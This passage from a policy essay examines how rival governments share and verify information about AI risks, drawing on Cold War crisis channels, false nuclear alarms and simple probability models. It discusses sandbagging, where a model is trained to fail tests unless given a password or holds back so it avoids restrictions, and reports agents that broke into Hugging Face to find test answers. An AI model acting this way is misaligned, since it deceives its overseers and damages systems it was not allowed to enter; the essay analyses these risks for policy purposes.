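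*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to what the opponent does. The finding comes from exploratory analysis, and players risked only their own payoffs, so it is weak evidence of how governments would act when facing a shared risk of disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Sputnik and South Africa's nuclear weapons. Sputnik showed Washington that its rival was slightly ahead, and the first American satellite followed within four months, which supports their account well. South Africa built its weapons in secret from the 1970s and set off no race. This case supports their account less, because South Africa had no close competitor who would have raced if the secret had come out.

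Accurate information can also come too late to matter. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of an atomic bomb seriously, later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Yet the Manhattan Project kept taking risks after Germany was clearly losing the war. By then it had its own budget, staff and momentum, as a large AI project would.

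The Cuban example is a reason to be careful about publicizing the results of joint AI tests. An American official who cited the results as proof that China was years behind would be giving much the same speech as Gilpatric. Two governments can agree to publish what they learned about a danger and keep the comparison between their models private.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want rivals to see each other's progress so that they can threaten to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state raced to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would feel threatened whether it kept control of the technology or lost it. They would disable the project before it succeeded, and because every state would know this, none would have much reason to try.

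The argument depends on governments being able to see each other's progress, because a government can't disable a project it doesn't know about. MAIM requires much more information than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power deters an attack by being able to retaliate afterwards, so it mainly needs weapons that would survive the attack. Under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival finishes, so it must know how close the rival is. Satellite pictures of the rival's data centers can't show that. A government that misjudged its rival's progress could sabotage a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

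Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails if the first country to deploy advanced AI gains a near-permanent advantage. Each side would then be tempted to launch an unfinished and unsafe system to keep the other from going first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the same danger, and its players race and deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. If that were right, knowing a rival's capabilities could be disastrous, because a government that saw its rival a few weeks from success would launch its own system first.

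That conclusion comes from assuming that governments see the harm of coming second as practically unlimited. In the Oxford model, losing is never worse than a disaster, so a team facing near-certain disaster has little to gain from winning. Leaders who believed that a rushed launch would probably kill their own citizens would have a strong reason to hesitate. The critics are right, though, that MAIM works only if sabotage is quicker and more reliable than a rushed launch, which nobody has tested.

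MAIM would also make governments less willing to take part in joint tests. If a test showed that an American model was close to a dangerous threshold, a rival might attack the laboratory that built it, so the US government would want to hide the model. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is most severe here, because the inspecting state has openly said that it might use what it learns to attack.

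Even if tests revealed all of a rival's AI capabilities, its intentions would remain uncertain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and knows whether it would abuse that advantage. The other state can only guess, and its decision depends on that guess.

### Which results a rival can believe

In most of these models, everyone knows the truth once information is public. But a government that receives a rival's test result has to decide whether to believe it, and some results are much easier to prove than others.

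A laboratory can prove that its model has a capability by demonstrating it in front of witnesses. It has no comparable way to show that its best model lacks a capability, or that it has no better model. In 1957, anyone could check that Sputnik was in orbit, but other countries had only Khrushchev's word about his missile factories. To convince Washington that he had just a handful of missiles, he would have had to open most of his country to inspection.

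Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 percent chance that an American laboratory has a model able to attack water utilities on its own. The laboratory then reports that its best model failed a test of this ability. If a laboratory with such a model would hide it half the time, the officials should lower their estimate only to about 18 percent (0.15 ÷ 0.85). If it would always hide it, they should stay at 30 percent. If Chinese witnesses saw the model succeed in a test attack, the estimate would rise to 100 percent.

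Honest disclosure is therefore better at alarming a rival than at calming it. The most calming message, "we are further behind than you think", is also among the hardest to prove. A statement without evidence proves even less, since the sender gives up nothing by making it.

A model's poor test results can also be deliberate, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer may have trained the model to fail certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. A rival's testers could look for uneven skills, such as writing excellent software but failing to find a simple flaw in it. They could also train the model further to see whether the missing skill suddenly appears. To do this well, they would need the kind of deep access that leaks know-how.

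It would be worse if a model held back without being told to, for instance because it had learned in training that high scores lead to restrictions. American officials could then report in good faith that the model had failed a test it was able to pass. Trust between the governments would not help, because both would believe the same false result. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that don't know their own capabilities are the safest, but they do know how much risk they are taking, which a government with a sandbagging model would not.

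Unreleased models are probably a more common problem. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR, could track a laboratory's internal research and shorten how long its progress stays hidden. This could reassure other American laboratories, but China would have little reason to rely on an American organization. The two countries would need evaluators they both accept, or a way to check the evaluators' work.

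Ding recommends comparing voluntary warnings with confidential evaluation logs that developers must give to an oversight body, which could see what the laboratories had chosen not to publish. Two rival countries could use a weaker version. Each laboratory would give a neutral third party a sealed record of every major test as it happened, and the other country could ask to open a few records a year later, when they were less sensitive. A laboratory could still leave out a test, but it would have to decide to do so before knowing which records the other country would ask to open.

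A rival can also check some claims after a model is released, without any new institution. Suppose an American laboratory reports in March that its unreleased model completed 12 of 60 agreed hacking tasks, and then releases the model in September. Chinese testers can then run the same tasks. If the model completes about 12, they have some reason to believe the laboratory's next report. If it completes 40, the laboratory either lied or tested badly, and Beijing should discount the laboratory's next report. This check doesn't work for models that the laboratory keeps for its own research and never releases, which are the ones a rival has the most reason to worry about.

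## Lies sent through crisis channels

A government that receives a warning or a denial during a crisis may have to act on it within hours, whereas a rival can check a laboratory's test report months later, once the model is on sale. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American and Soviet leaders exchanged messages through a spy, an ambassador, a foreign minister and a television reporter. Some of the messages were lies, and others were unauthorized.

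### The spy and the ambassador

Georgi Bolshakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer in Washington. In May 1961, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, told him that Khrushchev's circle would probably welcome truthful information from him. The two men met dozens of times over the next 18 months, according to Hot Air's *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia* (2017).

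In the summer and early autumn of 1962, Bolshakov passed on assurances that Khrushchev would send no offensive weapons to Cuba and would do nothing disruptive before the American elections in November. Meanwhile, Soviet ships were carrying nuclear missiles to the island. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) calls such deception the foundation of the whole venture. The deception gave Moscow several weeks before an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on October 14.

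Bolshakov may not have known that his messages were false. The editor's note to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry* (Dobrynin, 1962) states only that Moscow had used him to mislead the Kennedys. He was probably ignorant, because Moscow hid the missiles from its own ambassadors and a messenger who believes his message is more convincing. But he worked for military intelligence, so he may have known. The Kennedys stopped using him regardless. On November 5, a *Washington Post* column described the deception without naming him, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, concluded that Robert Kennedy was behind the column.

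Dobrynin had misled the Americans as well. On September 4, Robert Kennedy warned him of the gravest consequences if the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, and Dobrynin assured him that it never would. In *Interview with Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin* (2012), he recalled that Moscow had told him nothing about the deployment and had instructed him to deny, whenever asked, that there were offensive weapons in Cuba. Valerian Zorin, the ambassador to the United Nations, had the same instructions and repeated the denial in public. Dobrynin called this position "stupid" and "dangerous", because an ambassador who doesn't know the facts can mislead the other government, and also his own when he advises it.

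He also offered the excuse that Moscow considered the missiles defensive, since they would deter an American invasion of Cuba, and that nobody had asked him directly about nuclear missiles. The excuse is weak, because Robert Kennedy had plainly been talking about missiles that could reach the United States. But it shows how a vague word like "defensive" can help a liar. Officials on an AI incident channel would do better to ask whose system is involved, what it has entered and whether it is still running than to ask whether the incident is "hostile".

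### Gromyko at the White House

President Kennedy had known about the Soviet missiles in Cuba for two days when the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited him on October 18. JFK Library's *Memorandum of Conversation with Andrei Gromyko* (1962) records Gromyko stressing the word "defensive" as he described the weapons that Soviet specialists were teaching Cubans to use. Kennedy did not mention the photographs of the missiles. He said he had taken the Soviet assurances at face value, and read aloud from a statement he had made in September.

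Each man was therefore deceiving the other, and Kennedy was more successful. Gromyko (1962), in *From the cable on the conversation between Gromyko and Kennedy*, told Moscow that the president trusted the Soviet account. The next day he reported that the situation was "completely satisfactory" (quoted by Raymond Garthoff in the same bulletin as Fursenko and Naftali's *Using KGB Documents*). Kennedy gained four more days to choose a response in secret before announcing a naval blockade on television on October 22.

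Gromyko's lie gained him nothing, and it damaged the channels that both sides were about to need. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962) describes Robert Kennedy's visit to the Soviet embassy the following evening, when he was angry and repeated himself. Dobrynin asked why the president had not used a confidential channel before starting down such a dangerous path. Kennedy replied that there would have been no point if the foreign minister gave false assurances. He also realized during the conversation that Dobrynin did not know about the missiles. Kennedy told a small lie of his own by saying he had come on his own initiative, when according to The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017), the president had asked him to go.

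### Messages without authority

On the same day, two American journalists close to Robert Kennedy met Bolshakov and suggested a trade in which the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States would remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The president seems not to have approved the offer. The American Interest argues that Bolshakov's reports, along with a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann, probably did much to persuade Khrushchev to demand the trade publicly on October 27, which made a settlement seem less likely on the most dangerous day of the crisis. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, later told Fidel Castro that Soviet leaders had not considered the Turkish bases until they read Lippmann. But Mikoyan was hiding the final bargain from Castro at the time, so his account doesn't settle whether the column or Bolshakov's reports mattered more.

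A second unauthorized exchange began on October 26, when John Scali, a reporter for ABC News, had lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov, the head of the KGB's Washington station. They discussed a settlement in which the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States would promise not to invade. Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had proposed it, while Feklisov told Moscow that the idea was Scali's. Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought it was the first concrete Soviet offer and sent Scali back that evening to say that the highest authorities were interested.

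Fursenko and Naftali traced Feklisov's report through KGB files. It reached Moscow at 2:20 p.m. on October 27 and sat in the KGB chairman's office for four hours. By the time the Foreign Ministry received it, Khrushchev had sent Kennedy his demand about Turkey. The Kremlin had not made the offer and did not know about it, yet Kennedy was convinced that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev.

The two sides' records of the evening meeting also differ. Feklisov suggested that American forces should leave the southern United States under UN observation. By Scali's account, Scali avoided the subject because it went beyond his instructions. In the KGB's record (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1962), he replied that the president could secretly promise to withdraw the troops. The records could differ without either man lying, since each was summarizing a tense conversation from memory, and neither government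 had a text to compare with the other's.

### The bargain over Turkey

To end the crisis, President Kennedy sent his brother Robert to Dobrynin on the evening of October 27 instead of using the Scali channel. According to Dobrynin's cable, which the National Security Archive has published, Robert Kennedy said that the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and could remove the Jupiters within four or five months, but that the president could say nothing publicly about Turkey because doing so would tear NATO apart.

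During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the secret message to Khrushchev was true, but President Kennedy misled others about it. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how he told former President Harry Truman that he had rejected Khrushchev's demand to remove US missiles from Turkey, and gave Dwight Eisenhower the same impression. He also secretly edited a magazine article that accused his UN ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, of wanting "a Munich" because Stevenson had favored a missile trade. When Khrushchev tried to confirm the bargain in a private letter, Robert Kennedy handed it back, saying it could ruin his political career if it became public.

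The denials lasted 25 years. Robert Kennedy's diary described the bargain, but his editor, Theodore Sorensen, cut it from the book published after Kennedy's death. Sorensen admitted this in 1989, when Dobrynin pressed him. By then the Kennedy Library had begun to release tapes of the president's meetings, and McGeorge Bundy, the president's former national security adviser, had revealed the secret assurance.

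Secrecy let Kennedy make a concession he thought he could not make in public. The effect of the concession is uncertain, since The American Interest points out that Khrushchev had decided to give in before Dobrynin's report arrived. The lies also did lasting harm, because they led a generation of officials to conclude from the crisis that a president wins by refusing to bargain.

### A threat and an alert, October 1973

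Eleven years later, Washington and Moscow had a hotline, regular summits and a policy of détente. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, and the two governments agreed on a ceasefire for October 22. Israeli forces kept advancing and trapped an Egyptian army. National Security Archive documents show that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline to protest.

President Nixon replied, incorrectly, that Israel had stopped fighting. Brezhnev had some reason for suspicion. According to *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Quandt, 2023), the Israeli ambassador reported that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had privately told him on October 23 that the United States would not press Israel to return to the ceasefire lines. Quandt was on the White House staff at the time.

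At about 10 p.m. on October 24, the Soviet embassy delivered a letter, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973). In it, Brezhnev proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. If the United States refused, the Soviet Union would have to "consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Kissinger took this as a threat to send Soviet troops. He met with other senior officials, and at about 11:30 p.m. they put American forces around the world on Defcon 3, the highest level of readiness in peacetime. They also drafted a reply in Nixon's name. Kissinger wrote that Nixon was asleep and that Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, refused to wake him.

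Soviet leaders were baffled. Victor Israelyan, a Foreign Ministry official, attended the Politburo's meeting the next day and described it in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* (1993). Brezhnev asked why the Americans thought he was threatening them. The defense minister wanted to call up 50,000 to 70,000 men, and others wanted a Soviet alert. Brezhnev, who did not know that Nixon had slept through the White House meeting on the American alert, suggested that they not respond at all. "Nixon became too nervous; let us cool him down," he said.

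According to Israelyan, the Soviet general staff had no plan to intervene. If so, Brezhnev was bluffing, or his message sounded more threatening to the Americans than it did to him. American officials had other reasons to worry. JTA reports on CIA briefings about a Soviet ship suspected of carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. But Goodman, who worked on the CIA's task force for the war, writes in *The Russian influence and Israel* (2023) that no intelligence pointed to a Soviet intervention. Both claims can be true, because a suspected weapons shipment does not show that the Soviets planned to send troops.

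In his *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig* (1973), Dobrynin complained that Kissinger and his deputy had phoned him almost every hour through the night to ask that Moscow do nothing until Nixon's reply arrived. Neither man mentioned the alert, and the reply, which came at about 6 a.m., didn't mention it either. In *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1973), Dobrynin wrote that he heard about it on the radio. Kissinger had wanted to shock the Soviet leaders and expected them to notice the alert themselves. They did notice it, but without an explanation they could not see what they had done to cause it.

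The channel worked better later that morning. An intercepted message seemed to show Soviet troops on their way to Cairo, and Kissinger phoned Dobrynin, who told him they were a small group of ceasefire observers. The two governments had agreed on that ceasefire only days earlier, so the explanation was plausible. Tensions soon eased, though Quandt thinks the alert helped end détente.

### Why rivals bluff

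In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two states fight when both would save money and lives by agreeing on the likely outcome in advance. One of his answers was that each state has private information, such as how much it is willing to suffer, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

In a simple example, two states dispute something worth 100. State A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 15. War is then worth 45 to A and 25 to B, so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 45 and 75. But if A can convince B that war would cost A only 5, B will think A won't accept less than 55. The bluff could gain A up to 10. B knows this and discounts what A says, so even if A really would fight rather than accept less than 55, B may not believe it until A fights.

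Brezhnev's letter was what theorists call cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice and doesn't bind the sender. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out when such messages are still informative in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their main example, applied here to an AI incident, the sender knows how serious the incident is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to respond at exactly that level, while the sender wants a response that is higher by an amount b. For each of them, a response twice as far from their ideal is four times as bad.

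If the receiver believed exact numbers, the sender would always add b to the true one, so only rough grades can be credible. When b is 0.1, the sender can credibly call an incident "minor" if it is below 0.3 and "serious" if it is above. The receiver responds to "minor" with 0.15 and to "serious" with 0.65, the middle of each range. A sender facing an incident of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong grade. When b is 0.01, up to seven grades are possible. When b is 0.25 or more, nothing the sender says is informative.

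A US-China channel should therefore have a few broad levels of severity. It will work best for dangers that both governments want to stop, such as an AI agent loose on the internet that obeys neither of them.

### What a denial is worth

A government finds a foreign AI agent in its networks and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other state sent it deliberately. It asks the other state, which denies it. An innocent state would send such a denial 90 percent of the time and would otherwise be too slow or confused to answer. A hostile state would send one 60 percent of the time. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 such incidents.

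| What the government receives | Hostile cases (of 200) | Innocent cases (of 800) | Chance that the incident was hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | 120 | 720 | 14% |
| No denial | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Evidence that is hard to fake | 20 | 720 | 3% |

The denial lowers the estimate only from 20 to about 14 percent, since most hostile states also deny. Silence raises it to 50 percent. The last row assumes there is some piece of evidence that innocent states can produce 90 percent of the time but hostile states only 10 percent of the time. Producing it lowers the estimate to about 3 percent.

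That assumption is optimistic for the first days of an AI incident. OpenAI took more than a week to learn that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If innocent states could produce the evidence only 30 percent of the time, receiving it would still lower the estimated probability of guilt to about 8 percent, but not receiving it would raise that probability only to 24 percent. A government should therefore give a rival time to investigate before treating missing evidence as a sign of guilt.

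### Three lies about AI

The break-ins of 2026 have given attackers a believable excuse. A state could send an agent to steal documents from a rival's ministry and, if the rival noticed, report that the agent had escaped from a test. Logs from the state's own laboratory would prove little, because the state could forge them. The victim's records are better evidence, because they can show what the agent was looking for. OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a test, and it would be harder to explain why an escaped agent went straight to military plans. The accused state could also reveal the software flaws that the agent used, and shut the agent down at a moment the victim chose, so that the victim could watch the activity stop. These steps would do little harm to an innocent laboratory, but a spy agency would lose its access. They are weaker evidence of innocence if a spy agency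 could already have taken the documents it wanted.

A government might instead invent a danger to slow its rival down. For example, it could report that a promising training method had made a model uncontrollable, hoping the rival would abandon the method. The two sides' interests are far apart here, so under Crawford and Sobel's model the warning alone would carry little information. The rival can ask for enough detail to repeat the experiment on a small model, and check whether the sender has stopped using the method itself. It should also ask whether the scientists who deliver the warning saw the results, because they may, like Dobrynin, be sincerely repeating what their government told them.

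Forgery is different because the liar may be a third party. Criminals or another state could clone a duty officer's voice and announce an attack, or confirm one that never happened. Both governments want to prevent this, so it is the easiest of the three problems to work on together. The first Washington-Moscow hotline carried text rather than speech, encrypted with one-time tapes that the two countries exchanged through their embassies. A modern line could use digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Officials would exchange keys in person, and they would number and date every message so that nobody could replay an old one. The receiver would confirm any serious message by calling back through a second route. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 are a good reason to use the newer post-quantum standards.

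A signature proves which office sent a message, but not that the message is true or that the government approved it. A signature would have identified Feklisov as the KGB's man in Washington, but Kennedy would still have been wrong to think he spoke for Khrushchev. The 1973 letter in Nixon's name would also have passed a signature check. Each message should therefore state who approved it and whether it is an official position, a first report or one officer's suggestion.

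### Signals that cost something

A sender can make a claim more credible by doing something a liar would be unwilling to do. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished two ways to do this. A leader can tie their own hands, for instance by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or sink costs by spending money up front, for instance on moving troops.

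In September 1962, President Kennedy warned publicly that offensive missiles in Cuba would raise the gravest issues, which made it harder for him to back down. The warning was credible but late, because Khrushchev had decided in May to send the missiles. The US alert of 1973 was also a costly signal, and it shows that such signals can be dangerous. It left the Politburo indignant and puzzled, and some members wanted to respond by mobilizing Soviet forces.

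Governments can choose signals that don't frighten anyone when an AI incident occurs. A state that reports a loss of control could suspend similar tests for a month and let the other side check that the computers are idle. It could also announce the accident publicly, which would embarrass its own companies and let journalists and outside researchers examine its account. Either is safer than putting cyber forces on alert, which a rival may read as preparation for another attack.

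Independent evidence exposed the Soviet lies in 1962. When Dobrynin complained about American flights over Cuba, Robert Kennedy answered that without them "we would still be believing what Khrushchev had said". A government that relies on an AI incident channel also needs an independent way to check claims, such as good network records and technical staff who can compare them with what a foreign laboratory sends.

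### Does repeated use punish liars?

Governments will use a crisis channel many times, so the risk of losing credibility deters small lies, but it may not deter big ones. Suppose an honest channel is worth 1 a year to a government, and the government values each year 10 percent less than the one before. The channel's future is then worth 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If the rival catches half of all lies and never listens again after catching one, the government loses 4.5 on average by lying. No government would give up that much to hide a minor accident, but it might to hide an attack that it values at 20. Khrushchev evidently thought that missiles in Cuba were worth more than Bolshakov's credibility. A record of honest messages can also make a big lie more effective, because the rival has learned to believe the sender.

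Lying through a crisis channel is also hard to punish. The Kennedys cut off Bolshakov, but they still needed to reach Khrushchev, so within days they were bargaining with Dobrynin, who had given them the same false assurances. When Robert Kennedy returned Khrushchev's letter on October 30, he told Dobrynin that the missiles in Cuba had brought suspicion "even into confidential channels", according to a record from the National Security Archive. He then asked Moscow to accept an oral promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Moscow accepted, and the United States removed them the next spring.

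Washington and Beijing can't replace each other either, so a government that catches the other in a lie will probably keep answering the line but believe less of what it hears. In the foreign agent example, the deceived government might conclude that hostile states deny involvement as often as innocent ones. A denial would then leave its estimate at 20 percent, even if the next agent really had escaped.

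## False alarms, misrouted warnings and unanswered calls

A government can be dangerously misinformed even when nobody is lying to it. Its own equipment may show an attack that isn't happening, a truthful warning may go to the wrong office and not be passed on, or the other side may not answer a call. American missile warning staff dealt with several false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and they left unusually good records of how they determined that the alarms were false.

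### Phantom missiles at NORAD

NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, used satellites to detect the heat of rocket engines and ground radars to track the missiles themselves. It sent its analysis to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

Duty officers in the US missile warning system regularly held conference calls about unclear signals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counted 3,703 routine calls from January 1979 to June 1980 and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America, or about seven calls a day in all. Only four incidents reached the next stage, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody had ever convened the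 final stage, which included the president.

Two of the four false alarms began with real objects. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, a White House military aide, took the warning call at four in the morning and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles for training, and the first estimate of where one might land included part of North America.

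On November 9, 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live computer system, and screens showed 1,400 missiles on their way. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Staff phoned the radar sites, which had detected no attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The satellites had detected nothing either, and the alarm was over in about six minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says test software had somehow moved into the warning display, disputing the usual account that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. It also reports that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

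At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks.

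A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent a test message to check that its lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. NORAD's staff couldn't see the mistake because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

Even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Engineers added a software check to catch a repeat, but when the fault returned on June 6, the check did not immediately identify it, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Staff did not escalate that alarm to a senior conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), but some bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed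 the format of its test messages and gave staff a screen showing outgoing warnings. These fixes were sensible, but false events were still occurring in the mid-1980s, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June errors had brought the United States nowhere near nuclear war, because people checked the data before doing anything irreversible. That seems right for those two days. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have been jumpier if a real Soviet missile test had coincided with the fault, or if relations had been worse. The senators also noted "an air of confusion" after the officers recognized the data as false and searched for the source, and found it unclear whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with a computer fault.

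These mistakes concerned Moscow too, because Soviet warning staff might have reacted to the American alerts. Five days after the November alarm, Brezhnev wrote privately to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Pentagon drafted a reply calling parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow answered that the reply was not satisfactory. The two governments had already signed a secret protocol in 1976 on urgent messages about nuclear incidents. Washington could have sent a plain account of the fault the same day and risked little more than embarrassment.

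### A chatbot's report and a Chinese ship

On September 18, 2026, a week before Trump and Xi announced the AI incident channel, CNN reported a false alarm that an AI system had helped to produce. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

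*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up the result in the military's usual format for such reports. Military planes were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

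The account rests on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted, and Beijing might only have protested furiously. Still, two of the sources independently described troops preparing to board, and the mistake got much further than it should have.

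At NORAD, a duty officer who doubted a warning could ask whether the satellites and radars had detected the same thing. The chatbot merged its sources into one conclusion, which made that comparison impossible, and the familiar format made the result look like ordinary analysis. Somebody did check the result, but only at the last moment. Schuler adds that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

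In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Shen Yi of Fudan University calls for US-China mechanisms to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and notes that these need not involve sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. A channel could have given Washington a quick way to ask about the cargo before sending troops, though it would not have revealed the error itself, which was in a classified American report. A Chinese denial would have proved little, but shipping papers and port records would have given American analysts something to check.

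### How often an alert is right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose a government's networks produce 10,000 anomalies a year, such as strange logins and unexplained traffic, and 1 percent of them are hostile. A detector catches 95 percent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. That makes 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, so the chance that an alert is right is

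(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16,

or about 16 percent.

Now suppose the United States and China promise to report AI incidents to each other, which gives the staff another 10,000 events a year to screen. Nearly all are accidents, and only 0.1 percent are attacks, for instance by criminals. The number of alerts almost doubles, but only about ten of the new alerts are real attacks. If the staff have time to investigate 590 alerts a year and pick them at random, they will now find about 56 attacks. Before the agreement, they would have found all 95 that the detector flagged.

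Notifications can also have the opposite effect, because staff can close a case if a notice explains an anomaly they have already seen. The table compares these possibilities, along with a second check that has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently.

| Situation | Alerts a year | Real attacks among them | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 590 | 95 | 16% |
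| Notices add 10,000 minor events | about 1,100 | about 105 | 10% |
| Notices explain half of the harmless anomalies | about 340 | 95 | 28% |
| A second, independent check | 115 | 90 | 78% |

A notification duty therefore helps if its notices are specific enough for the receiver to match them to something it has detected. The time, the network addresses and the type of agent would often be enough. A notice that an American company "experienced a loss-of-control event" only gives the receiver another warning to sort through.

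The second check brings the largest improvement, but it also means missing about five more attacks. NORAD applied this principle by using two kinds of sensor. The benefit disappears if both checks rely on the same source, as when two officers read the same chatbot summary.

Tension between the countries also affects how likely an alert is to be right. If 10 percent of anomalies were hostile, an alert from the single detector would be right about 68 percent of the time, so it is reasonable to take alerts more seriously in a crisis. But equipment also breaks down in a crisis, and officers who expect an attack may mistake a faulty chip for one. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks low tension helped NORAD's staff stay skeptical in November 1979, although the National Security Archive describes US-Soviet relations as already difficult by then.

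### The notice that never reached the radar crew

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway's northwest coast to study the northern lights. It was larger than the research rockets usually launched there and climbed to more than 1,400 kilometers. To Russian radar operators near Murmansk, it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Russian planners had long feared that a single warhead exploding at high altitude could blind their radars before a larger attack.

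Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. The warning went up the chain of command to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to the commanders of the nuclear forces. The radars showed the rocket heading away from Russia, and it came down near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

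Experts disagree about how dangerous this was. Relations between Russia and the West were fairly good, and skeptics point out that Yeltsin had reason to talk up the episode because it drew attention away from an unpopular war in Chechnya. But nobody seriously disputes that the notice went astray. Russia's foreign ministry received a letter about a science project and, in a very ordinary mistake, did not get it to the people who watched for missiles.

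The same could easily happen to an AI notice. In 2026, the US Treasury and China's trade negotiators ran the AI talks, and neither has much to do with the technicians who monitor a power company's network. If an American laboratory warned that one of its agents had escaped and might be scanning Chinese servers, a receipt from a ministry in Beijing would show only that the ministry had the message, but the sender would also need to know when the network defenders had it.

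### A missile into Pakistan

In 2022, the Indian government knew it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan but didn't send a notice in time. The supersonic cruise missile flew about 124 kilometers into Pakistan on the evening of March 9 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked it, and a military spokesman announced the intrusion the next day. India did not publicly admit until March 11 that it had fired the missile by accident during routine maintenance.

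India could have explained the accident quickly over the military hotline that senior officers on both sides have used for decades, but Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately. A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to give advance notice of ballistic missile tests. It doesn't cover cruise missiles, and no agreement could have required advance notice of an accident.

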